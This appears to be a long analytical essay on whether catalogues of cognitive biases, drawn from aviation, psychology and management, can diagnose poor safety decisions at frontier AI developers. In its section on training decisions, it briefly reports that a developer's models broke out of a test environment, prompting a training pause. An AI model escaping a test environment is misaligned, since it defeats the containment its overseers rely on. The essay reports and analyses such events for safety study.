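# Cognitive bias taxonomies as diagnostic tools for safety decisions at AI developers

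## What would it take for a list of biases to diagnose a bad safety decision?

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure of judgment from the facts or from a standard of good reasoning. A pilot who reads every dial a little too hopefully has a bias, and anyone who knows about it can predict which way the next reading will err, which isn't possible with a one-off mistake. Psychologists have described many biases, and trainers in aviation, medicine and business have gathered them into catalogues, which are structured lists of judgment failures that pilots, doctors and executives learn to look for in themselves. A catalogue that groups its entries by a stated principle is a taxonomy. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, make decisions in which the same failures could do great harm, which raises the question of whether a catalogue could identify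 their bad decisions. No published study seems to have scored these companies' decisions with a catalogue and then checked the scores against later events, and most of the evidence comes from other fields.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a new version of its chatbot. The automated tests look good, and the small group of users who tried it preferred it to the old one. Three employees who have spent days talking to the model feel that something is off, but they can't describe the fault, let alone measure it. The company releases the model. An auditor with a list of biases would easily find some that fit: overconfidence (being surer than the facts warrant), groupthink (a close group's pursuit of agreement at the cost of realistic appraisal), and perhaps a bias toward numerical evidence. But if the company had held the model back, the same auditor could have written that three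 vivid impressions had outweighed a mass of data. Because the auditor can use the list to fault either decision, it gives no information about which one was wrong.

### The decisions in question

A safety decision is a choice to train, test, release, restrict or stop an AI system when harm is possible. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends on such choices, including whether developers will hold a model back "when something looks wrong". Training decisions come earlier and are less visible than release decisions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stopped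 parts of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its models broke out of a test environment. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller ones continued.

Choices about testing are the easiest to overlook. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that ChatGPT updates went through at the time: automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and invented facts served more to track progress. Well before any particular release meeting, somebody had decided which results could stop a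 launch, and an audit of the meeting alone will miss that decision.

Many developers publish rules for these choices, known as safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve. A framework typically names dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and sets thresholds above which a model needs specified safeguards. Nine of the twelve give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The rules also change. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy tied capability levels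 to required protections and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead requires published reports on whether the benefits of training or deploying a model justify the risks. In it, Anthropic does not promise to follow its own industry-wide recommendations alone, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. A framework gives an auditor a record of what a company said it would do, but it cannot settle whether a decision was good, because a company can follow weak rules and because people still make the central judgment of whether safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders may not even be able to tell whether a model has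 crossed a threshold. Forlini reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, while Constantin reported on the same day that it had come near it.

### What makes a decision poor

A safety decision is poor if the people who made it had good reason to choose otherwise, given what they knew or could have found out beforehand with reasonable effort. The result doesn't affect whether the decision was poor. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, state that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. They quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who describes every real decision as a bet that is good or bad depending on the stakes and the odds.

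The phrase "could have found out" needs a limit, because a company can always run one more test. It applies to a company that skipped a day's work on a fault its own staff suspected, but probably not to one that went without a two-year study. Reasonable judges will disagree about cases in between, and a list of biases won't resolve their disagreement.

Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine, crosses the quality of a decision with its result and gives each combination a name. Applied to the release meeting, the grid looks like this:

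| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | *Deserved win.* The team looks into the experts' unease, finds nothing and releases a harmless model. | *Bad beat.* The team looks into it and finds nothing. After release, users hit a fault that no affordable test would have shown. |
| **Poor decision** | *Dumb luck.* The team waves the unease away, and the model happens to be harmless. | *Just deserts.* The team waves the unease away, and the model does the harm that a day's testing would have revealed. |

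Both cells on the right end in harm, but only one involves a poor decision. The column's author regards dumb luck, where a poor decision turns out well, as the most damaging of the four, because the team is rewarded before anyone notices the flaw and then repeats the same process. Inquiries that open only after something has gone wrong don't cover those cases.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, with the odds stated. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations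 of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and varied whether the physician or the patient made the choice. The average ratings were 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Most of these people said that a judge should take the outcome into account, so they were arguably applying a standard they believed in. But the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count also gave higher ratings after success, 1.71 against 0.96. Although this is a small group and a single scenario, it suggests that reviewers can believe outcomes should not count and still be influenced by them.

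This outcome bias is separate from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been foreseeable once it is known. Hindsight bias makes reviewers overestimate how likely the outcome was when the decision was made. Outcome bias remains even when they know the true odds. In a real inquiry, the effects of the two biases can add up.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is legitimate evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. In that case, it is reasonable to suspect that a space-shuttle accident came from a bad decision, especially if the people involved have a motive to hide what they knew. Outsiders who judge AI developers are often in roughly that position, so a bad result gives them a reason to check the record. The result adds very little for people inside the company, who have access to the record.

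### Explaining, predicting and prompting

People use lists of biases for three different purposes, and evidence that a list works well for one purpose is not evidence that it works for the others.

One use of a list of biases is to explain a past failure. The investigator has to show that the bias was present before the outcome and that the group would probably have chosen differently without it, not just that the bias fits the story. This requires a comparison with sound decisions. If meeting minutes show as much confident talk before good release decisions as before bad ones, overconfidence does not explain the bad ones.

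To test whether a list of biases predicts failures, someone has to score a series of decisions, including routine ones, before the outcomes are known, and then compare the scores with the outcomes. A list can pass this test without explaining why decisions fail. For example, rushed meetings might score high on impulsivity and also go wrong more often because a deadline caused both.

The remaining use of the list is as a prompt that the team reads before it decides, in the hope of deciding better. The relevant evidence is then a comparison between teams that used the list and similar teams that did not. Diagnostic accuracy hardly matters for this use, because a question like "Has anyone here got a worry they can't put a number on?" might be valuable even if no psychologist could defend the entry it came from. An accurate diagnosis, on the other hand, may not change what the team does.

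### What a diagnostic tool has to show

To deserve the word "diagnosis", an audit with a catalogue would have to meet several requirements that medicine and psychology apply to their own tests. Reliability means that the same auditor, scoring the same record again some weeks later, reaches the same verdict. Inter-rater agreement means that independent auditors reach the same verdict as each other, beyond what chance would produce. Researchers often state it as kappa:

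kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two auditors each flag 43 of the same 100 decisions. If they flagged at random, they would still agree on about 51 of the 100. If they agree on 75, kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.49, roughly halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). Low agreement would make the list nearly useless for diagnosis, since when two auditors give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. Even high agreement doesn't prove the verdicts right, because two auditors who both know how the decisions turned out may share the same hindsight bias.

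Sensitivity is the share of poor decisions that the audit flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that it flags. Measuring either one requires an independent verdict on which decisions were poor, for example from a panel that reads the record with the outcome removed. Predictive validity is how well an audit score forecasts a later outcome. Companies run audits to act on the results, so people who receive the results should also go on to make better decisions than people who don't.

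### Why most flags can be wrong

Sensitivity gets quoted most, and taken alone it misleads. Take 100 safety decisions, of which 10 are poor, and an audit that flags 70% of the poor ones and 40% of the sound ones. (These rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones for AI developers.) The audit flags 7 of the 10 poor decisions and 36 of the 90 sound ones. That makes 43 flags, of which 7 are right, or about 16%. If the false-alarm rate falls to 10%, the picture changes a good deal:

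| Of 100 decisions, 10 of them poor | False-alarm rate 40% | False-alarm rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor decisions flagged | 7 | 7 |
| Sound decisions flagged | 36 | 9 |
| All flags | 43 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 44% |
| Poor decisions missed | 3 | 3 |

The audit catches the same seven poor decisions in both columns. The improvement comes entirely from flagging fewer sound decisions, and a long list of loosely worded biases is likely to flag many of them. The base rate, meaning the share of decisions that are poor, matters as much. With the 40% false-alarm rate, 43% of flags would be correct if 30 in 100 decisions were poor, but only about 3% would be correct if 2 in 100 were.

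Professionals have long confused "70% of poor decisions get a flag" with "70% of flagged decisions are poor." Meehl and Rosen noticed this error among their fellow psychologists in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993). Meehl and Rosen also complained that reports on psychological tests almost never gave base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test was more accurate than going by past frequencies. The imaginary audit is less accurate. Someone who calls every decision sound is right 90 times in 100, while the audit is right 61 times, or 88 with the lower false-alarm rate.

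In safety work a missed danger is worse than a needless review, but counting correct verdicts treats them as equally bad. Suppose that every flag leads to a full review, and that a review always finds the fault if there is one. At the 40% false-alarm rate, the audit then catches 7 poor decisions and causes 36 needless reviews, which is better than doing nothing if missing a poor decision is worse than about five needless reviews. Reviewing all 100 decisions would catch the other 3 as well but add 54 needless reviews, which is better still if a miss is worse than 18 needless reviews. Where the possible harm is catastrophic, a miss is surely far worse than that. A developer with a handful of such decisions a year should therefore review them all, and has little use for a screening test to choose among them.

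Checking the audit against real events would be hard because outcomes depend partly on luck. If harm follows 30% of poor decisions and 10% of sound ones, it would follow about 13% of the 43 flagged decisions and about 11% of the 57 unflagged ones. Telling those rates apart with ordinary statistical confidence would take about 7,000 decisions. No AI developer makes that many major safety decisions, so a test of such an audit would have to rely largely on panels that judge the decisions without knowing how they turned out.

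## What do the main catalogues of judgment failure contain?

An auditor who wants to score release decisions needs a list of judgment failures to score them against. The available lists vary in length and subject. Some cover errors in one person's reasoning, while others cover attitudes or the behaviour of a group. Their entries also come from very different sources, ranging from laboratory experiments to expert opinion.

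### Biases in one person's judgment

Most lists of individual biases descend from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 article by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They argued that people estimate odds with mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that usually work well but fail in predictable ways. With the representativeness heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how much it resembles a typical case. With availability, they go by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, they start from some number and adjust it too little. Tversky and Kahneman grouped each bias under the heuristic they thought produced it, so their article contains a taxonomy as well as a list. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang trace six biases to representativeness, including neglect of base rates and of sample size.

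Later research has made this scheme less tidy. Davies and Roy-Stang describe an experiment with two bets. In the first, a player draws seven times from a bag in which 10% of the marbles are red, and wins if at least one draw is red. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. In the second, 90% of the marbles are red, but the player wins only if all seven draws are red, which has a chance of 0.9⁷, or 48%. Participants consistently preferred the second bet, although it is worse. (The same mistake could matter in a safety decision: a release that can fail in seven independent ways, each with a 10% chance, is more likely to fail than not.) Tversky and Kahneman classified this preference as anchoring, because people start from the chance of a single draw and don't adjust far enough from it. Davies and Roy-Stang put it beside the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a combination of two things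 as more likely than one of them alone. Psychologists usually trace that fallacy to representativeness.

According to Davies and Roy-Stang, other researchers group biases by social level (individual, interpersonal or intergroup), and still others by the psychological need a bias serves, such as self-esteem or belonging. Groupthink has no obvious place among the 1974 heuristics, but it fits easily under belonging. Overconfidence could go under self-esteem, or under anchoring if people cling to their first estimate. Each scheme is reasonable, and none has replaced the others.

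*Before You Make That Big Decision* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2011) lists twelve questions for executives reviewing a team's proposal, instead of sorting biases by cause. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Question | Bias | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team stand to gain unusually from the proposal? | Self-interest | Review it with extra care |
| Has the team fallen in love with it? | Affect heuristic (liking a plan makes its risks look smaller) | Apply every other question strictly |
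| Did anyone disagree, and did the team explore why? | Groupthink | Ask for dissent, privately if necessary |
| Does the case lean on one memorable success? | Saliency bias | Ask for more comparisons |
| Did the team consider real alternatives? | Confirmation bias | Ask for more options |
| What would you want to know if you had to decide again in a year? | Availability bias | Keep checklists of the data needed |
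| Where did the numbers come from? | Anchoring | Estimate again from another starting point |
| Does the team assume that success in one area carries over to another? | Halo effect | Ask for further comparable cases |
| Is the team attached to its past decisions? | Sunk-cost fallacy, endowment effect | Decide as a new chief executive would |
| Is the main forecast too optimistic? | Overconfidence, planning fallacy, optimism, neglect of competitors | Use the record of similar projects |
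| Is the worst case bad enough? | Disaster neglect | Imagine that the plan has failed and explain why |
| Is the team too cautious? | Loss aversion | Share responsibility for the risk |

The reviewer answers the first three questions alone, asks the team the next six, and uses the last three to examine the proposal. This order is sensible for a meeting, but readers learn little from it about how the biases relate to each other. The twelve questions cover sixteen named biases, and the question about optimism covers four of them.

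Kahneman and colleagues insist that the reviewer must be independent of the team, because people almost never catch their own intuitive errors. An executive who picked the team for its known opinions, or who signalled a preference early, is in effect part of the team. One practical sign they give of this lost independence is that the company has begun to carry out the decision before anyone has made it. By that test, a chief executive who has already announced a launch date is poorly placed to review the release team's recommendation.

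### The pilot's five attitudes

Pilots use their list on themselves, which is exactly what Kahneman and colleagues think people cannot do well. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, teaches them to watch for five hazardous attitudes. Each has a telltale thought and an "antidote", a sentence that the pilot memorises. The FAA's *Aeronautical Decision-Making*, a chapter of its handbook for pilots, sets them out as follows:

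| Attitude | Telltale thought | What the pilot tends to do | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-authority | "Don't tell me." | Resents instructions, or regards rules as silly | "Follow the rules. They are usually right." |
| Impulsivity | "Do it quickly." | Does the first thing that comes to mind | "Not so fast. Think first." |
| Invulnerability | "It won't happen to me." | Takes chances, believing that accidents happen to others | "It could happen to me." |
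| Macho | "I can do it." | Takes risks to impress people | "Taking chances is foolish." |
| Resignation | "What's the use?" | Leaves the action to others, and may agree to unreasonable requests | "I'm not helpless. I can make a difference." |

A pilot who notices one of these thoughts should label it as hazardous and then state the antidote. Nothing on the list covers excessive caution. In the same chapter, the FAA describes an inexperienced pilot who cancels a flight over a small propeller nick that a more experienced pilot would judge low-risk, and none of the five attitudes obviously fits that pilot. The omission is defensible when a needless cancellation wastes an afternoon and a bad flight can kill people, though a company that withholds a useful product may judge the tradeoff differently.

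The list grew out of an FAA research programme that began in 1976. *Private Pilot Judgment Training in Flight School Settings* (Diehl and Lester, 1987) recounts that researchers at the University of Illinois first reviewed accidents from 1970 to 1974 and concluded that instructors could teach judgment. In about half of the fatal accidents that pilots had caused, the pilot had made a faulty decision, such as flying by sight into known bad weather. The FAA then commissioned Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University to write a course in judgment.

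The Embry-Riddle team wanted to know which patterns of thought lead pilots to break rules or fly beyond their abilities. Berlin, Gruber and colleagues report in *Pilot Judgment Training and Evaluation* (1982) that the team found little earlier research on this, so it asked experts in psychology and sociology for informed opinions. The five patterns came from those opinions, and the last was then called "external control". The FAA now writes that studies identified the five attitudes, which makes their origin sound more empirical than it was.

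The same team did use accident data for another part of the course. It examined nearly 600 accident briefs and found that pilots go wrong in three pairs of ways: they do something they shouldn't or fail to do something they should, they do too much or too little, and they act too early or too late. This classification is better than the five attitudes in that it has a clear principle and covers nearly any mistake. But it only describes mistakes, and the team had to rely on expert opinion to explain why pilots make them.

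Berlin and colleagues also wrote a self-test, and warned that it needed changes and validation before anyone could use it for diagnosis. A later version appears in the training manual *Aeronautical Decision Making for Student and Private Pilots* (Diehl, Hwoschinsky and colleagues, 1987). It presents ten situations, such as a pilot who is forty minutes late and skips most of the checks before take-off. The reader ranks five possible reasons from 1 (least likely) to 5 (most likely), and each reason represents one attitude. Since every situation uses the same five ranks, the five attitude scores always add up to 150, and a reader who is low on one attitude must be higher on another. The scores can therefore show which attitude is strongest within one pilot, but not whether that pilot is, say, more macho than other pilots. Whether they predict accidents is a separate question.

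### Janis's eight symptoms

The psychologist Irving Janis studied failures of judgment in groups rather than individuals. His *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) examines foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs, the US-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and describes eight symptoms of groupthink. Two involve overrating the group: an illusion of invulnerability and an unquestioned belief that the group is morally right. Two involve closed-mindedness, in which members collectively explain away warnings and hold a crude stereotype of their opponents. The other four keep the group uniform. Members censor their own doubts, mistake silence for unanimous agreement, and put pressure on anyone who objects, and some appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest.

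The pilot attitude called invulnerability is a person's belief that accidents happen to other people. Janis's illusion of invulnerability arises in groups, when members draw excessive optimism from each other, so people who are quite worried on their own can become bold in a meeting. A self-test that each member filled in alone could miss this completely.

Janis's remedies mostly make disagreement easier. He advised leaders to hold back their own preference at first, ask every member to raise objections, bring in outside experts, and hold a second meeting for remaining doubts. Kahneman and colleagues similarly say that a lack of dissent on a complex problem should raise concern, though they accept that some unanimity is genuine. They think people who resisted the pressure to conform deserve special attention.

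Janis, like any historian, knew how his cases had ended when he looked for symptoms of groupthink in them. Hindsight bias may therefore have influenced his findings, and later researchers have had to test his theory in other ways.

### Lists written for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, published *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* in 2008. The chapter lists biases that he thought could distort how people judge catastrophes of any kind. Nobody remembers a human extinction, for example, so the availability heuristic makes one seem less likely than it is. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will happen, as in the bet with the marbles, and extinction could come from any of several causes. His closing caution applies to every list in this section. Any uncomfortable but true idea will seem to fit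 the pattern of some psychological error, so a critic should show that the idea is factually wrong before diagnosing the person who holds it.

A shorter list, in the 2018 draft of a research agenda on AI and human survival, had stricter entry requirements. Its author wanted biases that had held up when psychologists repeated the original experiments, and that had an obvious bearing on AI risk. Five made it in:

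- *Illusion of control:* people expect to succeed more often than the facts warrant, which is awkward when the danger is a system that nobody can control.
- *Scope insensitivity:* people's intuitive judgments hardly respond to whether a harm is ten or a thousand times larger.
- *Escalation of commitment:* teams stick to a failing course, and software teams seem especially prone to it.
- *Mere-exposure effect:* people come to like what is familiar, so developers may trust a system partly because they have worked with it for months.
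- *Optimism bias:* people think they are less at risk than their peers.

The draft grouped these by the mistake they could cause, either failing to notice that a system is too powerful to stop or overrating how well its goals fit human survival. The author deliberately left out exaggerated fear, reasoning that it was not holding back AI development. A prospective co-author worried that academic AI researchers would not know the psychology and asked for the list to be removed, so it did not appear in the published agenda.

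Davies and Roy-Stang compiled their catalogue from papers on biases in project management and change management, a list from a group called the Decision Lab, and Yudkowsky's chapter. They selected entries that seemed relevant to AI, then dropped those with weaker evidence or no convincing example. They predict how each remaining bias might affect AI developers, policymakers or the public. For instance, a team that sees a few obvious harms before a launch might set narrow goals around those and miss the rest. They also suggest experiments to test these predictions. Because Davies and Roy-Stang drew on Yudkowsky's chapter, a bias that appears in both lists shouldn't count as confirmed twice.

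### Over two hundred names

Davies and Roy-Stang report that researchers have identified more than 200 biases. They complain that the same bias often has several names, that the underlying processes are unclear, and that nobody has a systematic, scientific way of grouping biases. All three problems appear in the lists above. Escalation of commitment is another name for the sunk-cost fallacy. Berlin and colleagues explain "macho" as close to overconfidence, plus a wish for admiration. The same name can also cover different things. Kahneman and colleagues use "availability bias" for overlooking missing information and "saliency bias" for relying on a memorable success, while Davies and Roy-Stang would put both under availability.

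Shortening a list by merging names can also be a mistake, because the merged biases may need different remedies. Davies and Roy-Stang treat the "illusory truth effect" and the "availability cascade" as one bias. The first usually means that repetition makes a claim more believable to a person, while the second usually means a social process in which a claim gains credibility as more people repeat it. A company could reduce the first by having reviewers check facts, but to reduce the second it might need to collect people's opinions before they hear each other's.

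When categories overlap, one error can be counted several times. *The Five Hazardous Attitudes, A Subset of Complacency* (Neff, 2022) analyses a business jet crash near Aspen, Colorado, in 2001 that killed all 18 people on board. About a minute after night officially began, the crew started an approach that was forbidden at night, then continued below the permitted height without seeing the runway. Neff finds all five attitudes in this flight and uses the decision to continue without seeing the runway as evidence of anti-authority, invulnerability and macho. An auditor who added up the attitudes would count that decision three times and conclude that the crew was worse than one that had made a single mistake of another kind. Neff also proposes that all five attitudes are forms of complacency. If he is right, separate scores for them would partly measure the same thing. But he reached this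 view after the crash, and nearly any fatal chain of errors would look complacent in retrospect.

Some biases predict opposite errors. People remember the first and last items in a series better than those in the middle (primacy and recency). If a board gives too much weight to the first test report, an auditor can write down primacy, and if it gives too much to the last, recency. Kahneman and colleagues have one question for excessive optimism and another for excessive caution. A harder pair for AI companies concerns past releases. Suppose a developer has released thirty models without serious harm. A team that ignores this record is neglecting the base rate, but one that relies on it may be making what Davies and Roy-Stang call a Black Swan error, in which a run of good results hides a small chance of disaster. Both warnings are sound in general, and an auditor who has only the names cannot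 tell which one applies.

A single bias in a catalogue can lead people to overestimate or underestimate danger. Davies and Roy-Stang write that availability may lead people to exaggerate the danger of AI after watching a film about killer robots, or to underrate it because no AI has ever caused an extinction. They also think that seeing patterns in random events could give safety staff a false sense of security or danger.

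A classification can include opposites and still be useful for diagnosis if there is a way to tell them apart. Doctors recognise both an overactive and an underactive thyroid, and a blood test shows which one a patient has. A bias catalogue would similarly need to state the conditions under which each bias occurs, or provide a measurement that shows which one is present. Overconfidence comes closest to meeting this requirement, since an auditor can compare stated forecasts with results. For most other entries, the auditor has to decide what the right judgment would have been and then pick the name that matches the direction of the error.

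These faults do little harm when a team uses the list only as a prompt, but they matter a great deal when the team uses it for scoring or diagnosis, as an example from a release decision shows.

### A refusal and a skipped review

At a hypothetical AI company, a release requires a signature from the researcher who runs the safety tests and a meeting of a review board. In 6 of 200 trials, the new model gave instructions it should have refused to give. The limit is 10, so the model passes. But all six failures came from the same kind of request, and the researcher wants another week to find out why. Her manager tells her to sign, and she refuses. Meanwhile, an executive decides the update is too small to need the review board, which won't meet until five days after the planned launch, and goes ahead without it.

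Anti-authority easily fits the executive, who regards a procedure as unnecessary and ignores it, which is almost the definition. But the manager can apply the same label to the researcher, because she puts her own opinion above a direct instruction and a written limit that the model has met. The antidote is to follow the rules because they are usually right. For the executive, that means going to the board, which is probably good advice, but for the researcher it seems to mean signing.

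The FAA's description of anti-authority makes an exception, since a pilot may always question authority that seems to be in error. Unfortunately, this excuses both the researcher and the executive, who also thinks the rule is mistaken. Diehl and colleagues are stricter about air traffic controllers, advising pilots to feel free to ask about an instruction but then to follow it. By that standard, the executive must go to the board, and the researcher must voice her doubts and then sign. Yet the FAA also tells pilots never to let anyone else, including controllers, make risk decisions for them, because the pilot in command is responsible for the flight. That would support the researcher if she is the one in command.

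In a cockpit, regulations settle who holds that role. In this company the researcher controls the signature and the executive controls the launch, so each can claim it. Neff observes that anti-authority pilots often distinguish between legitimate authority, such as a regulator or an employer's written procedures, and people who have no delegated power. This distinction helps a little, because if the rules leave the signature to the researcher's judgment, her manager has no authority over it and she is following the rules by refusing. But AI developers write many of their own safety rules and sometimes rewrite them, so the company could change who is disobedient by revising its rules.

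Janis would instead say that a member who refuses is doing what the group most needs, and that the manager's pressure on her is a symptom of groupthink. If she gave in and signed, she would be censoring her own doubts. She would also be showing resignation, since the FAA's description of that attitude includes going along with unreasonable requests. The pilot's list therefore has a label for her whether she refuses or signs. Skipping the board also looks bad under Janis's theory, because it keeps outside views from the people who are deciding. But if the board is a close group whose members always agree to delay, the executive could claim to be the dissenter.

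An auditor who wanted to find fault could use the lists like this:

| | Pilot's attitudes | Groupthink | Executives' checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher refuses** | Anti-authority | None: dissent is the cure | Loss aversion |
| **Researcher signs** | Resignation | Self-censorship | Groupthink |
| **Executive skips the board** | Anti-authority, impulsivity, invulnerability | Illusion of invulnerability | Overconfidence |
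| **Executive waits for the board** | Resignation | None | Loss aversion |

Every choice gets a label from at least two of the three lists. Skipping the board gets the most, but three of its labels (invulnerability, the illusion of invulnerability and overconfidence) are nearly the same criticism, so the count supports the researcher less than it may seem to.

Defenders of the pilot's list could object that the auditor is misusing it, because the attitudes describe reasons, not acts. An exercise in the training manual by Diehl and colleagues supports them. In it, a pilot takes off without cleaning the windshield, and the act can illustrate any of the five attitudes. The attitude is anti-authority if the pilot refuses because an instructor always insisted on cleaning it, resignation if they think cleaning is somebody else's job, impulsivity if they just want to get going, macho if they trust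 in their sharp eyesight, and invulnerability if they feel safe because they have flown with a dirty windshield before without trouble. By the same logic, the researcher is anti-authority only if she refuses because she resents being told what to do, so the label doesn't apply if she refuses because of the six failures.

The objection is correct, and it limits how an outsider can use the list. The researcher can ask herself whether she would still refuse if a colleague she admired had asked her to sign, but an auditor has to infer her reasons from emails and minutes. Her manager, who wants the signature, has a motive to infer the worst, and could use the label "anti-authority" to silence the person Janis would most want the group to hear.

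The two acts differ mainly in how they affected the company's checks, which has little to do with psychology. The researcher used a check that the company had created so that somebody could say no, and her refusal gave it another week to find a fault, whereas the executive removed a check and with it a chance to find one. An auditor can establish both facts from the record without guessing at anyone's attitude. This test still needs some judgment. An executive might be right to skip a board that cannot meet in time to approve an urgent security fix, and if a researcher refuses every release, the company learns nothing from her refusal of this one.

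## Do hazardous attitudes predict which pilots get into trouble?

Pilots have had a self-test for hazardous attitudes such as invulnerability and anti-authority since the 1980s, which makes aviation the closest precedent for an AI company that wants to score its own people for the same attitudes. Hazardous attitudes contributed to 86% of fatal accidents in general aviation (roughly, civil flying outside the airlines), according to a 2007 paper by Wetmore, Lu and Caldwell cited in *Gender Differences and their Relation to Hazardous Attitudes in Pilot Training* (Furedy, 2019). That figure covers only fatal accidents, so it doesn't measure how common the same attitudes are on flights that end safely.

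### Why the FAA's own questionnaire cannot rank pilots

The FAA's self-test makes the reader rank five reasons, one per attitude, for each bad decision. Diehl and colleagues concede that a safe pilot might reject all five, but they tell the reader to rank them anyway. A pilot who finds every reason absurd and a pilot who is tempted by every one could therefore give identical rankings, and nobody could tell from their answers which pilot is more dangerous.

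Psychologists call a scale like this ipsative, meaning that it compares a person's traits only with each other. Because the five scores always total 150 points, their covariances with an outcome such as the number of accidents must add up to zero across any group of pilots. Covariance measures how far two things rise and fall together. If pilots with high macho scores have more accidents, then a high score on at least one other attitude must go with fewer. So the questionnaire could never show that all five attitudes are hazardous, even if they are.

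A questionnaire on hazardous attitudes can show which attitude is most common. *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots* (Hunter, 2002) describes a 1984 study by Lester and Bombaci in which 43% of pilots chose the reason for a risky flight that reflected invulnerability, about twice the 20% expected if all five reasons had been equally popular. This may help an instructor plan a lesson, but it doesn't identify which pilots need the lesson most.

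### Hunter's replacement scales

David Hunter, a researcher at the FAA, published an evaluation of two replacements in 2005. Both drop the ranking and have pilots rate how far they agree with each statement on a five-point scale, so a pilot can score high on every attitude or low on every one. The shorter replacement, the Aviation Safety Attitude Scale, has 27 statements, such as "I am a very capable pilot" and "I would duck below minimums to get home" (Hyde and Cross, 2018, *The Relationship Between Pilot Attitudes and the Execution of Flight Safety Checklists*). Minimums are the lowest height to which a pilot may descend without seeing the runway. The longer replacement has 88 statements. According to Furedy, it grew out of work in 1991 by Holt and colleagues, who used car drivers to get a larger sample, because road accidents are much more common than air accidents.

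Hunter judged the rating scales clearly better than the FAA's ranking test on two criteria. The first was whether statements about the same attitude drew similar answers. The second was construct validity, which is whether scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts.

After the change, however, the scales no longer measured all five attitudes separately. When Hunter grouped the statements that pilots tended to answer alike, the short scale produced three groups: self-confidence, risk orientation (readiness to take chances) and safety orientation (caution). The long scale produced six: macho, resignation, anti-authority, impulsivity, worry and self-confidence. An auditor can't get a separate score for invulnerability from either scale, although a pilot who hardly ever worries may have much the same attitude. The short scale has no separate score for anti-authority either.

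Reliability is a further problem. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which runs from about 0 to 1 and shows how well the answers to a set of statements hang together. If the statements vary equally,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. Many researchers regard 0.7 as the minimum. Luciani, Veneziani and colleagues (2022), in *Safety at high altitude*, gave an Italian translation of the short scale to 80 pilots, with these results:

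| Subscale | Statements | Alpha | Average correlation implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 14 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Risk orientation | 8 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Safety orientation | 4 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Luciani and colleagues dropped safety orientation from their analysis. Self-confidence has a respectable alpha largely because the subscale is long. The last column shows that answers to any two of its statements are only weakly related. The sample was small and nobody had validated the translation, so these results don't show that the English original is unreliable. Low reliability also makes real correlations look smaller. If risk orientation truly had a correlation of 0.30 with accidents, the measured correlation would be only about 0.21 with a subscale whose alpha was 0.5.

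### What counts as trouble

Accidents are too rare to be a good measure of which pilots get into trouble. Hunter's 2002 study drew on about 400 pilots who visited an FAA-sponsored website, and only 4% had been in an accident in the previous two years. He calculated that with so few accidents, even the best possible predictor could not reach a correlation much above 0.40.

Hunter therefore asked about ten kinds of event, such as running low on fuel, stalling by mistake, or flying into cloud without an instrument flight plan, and added up the answers, on the reasoning that a pilot who is often in danger will sooner or later have an accident. He called the total a proxy and said somebody still had to establish its link with real accidents.

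Two of the ten questions are doubtful measures of trouble. One asks how often the pilot turned back or diverted because of bad weather, and the other asks about precautionary or forced landings at an airport other than the destination. Together they account for nearly three-fifths of the events Hunter's pilots reported. Turning back in bad weather is often the right decision, so the total partly counts good judgment as trouble.

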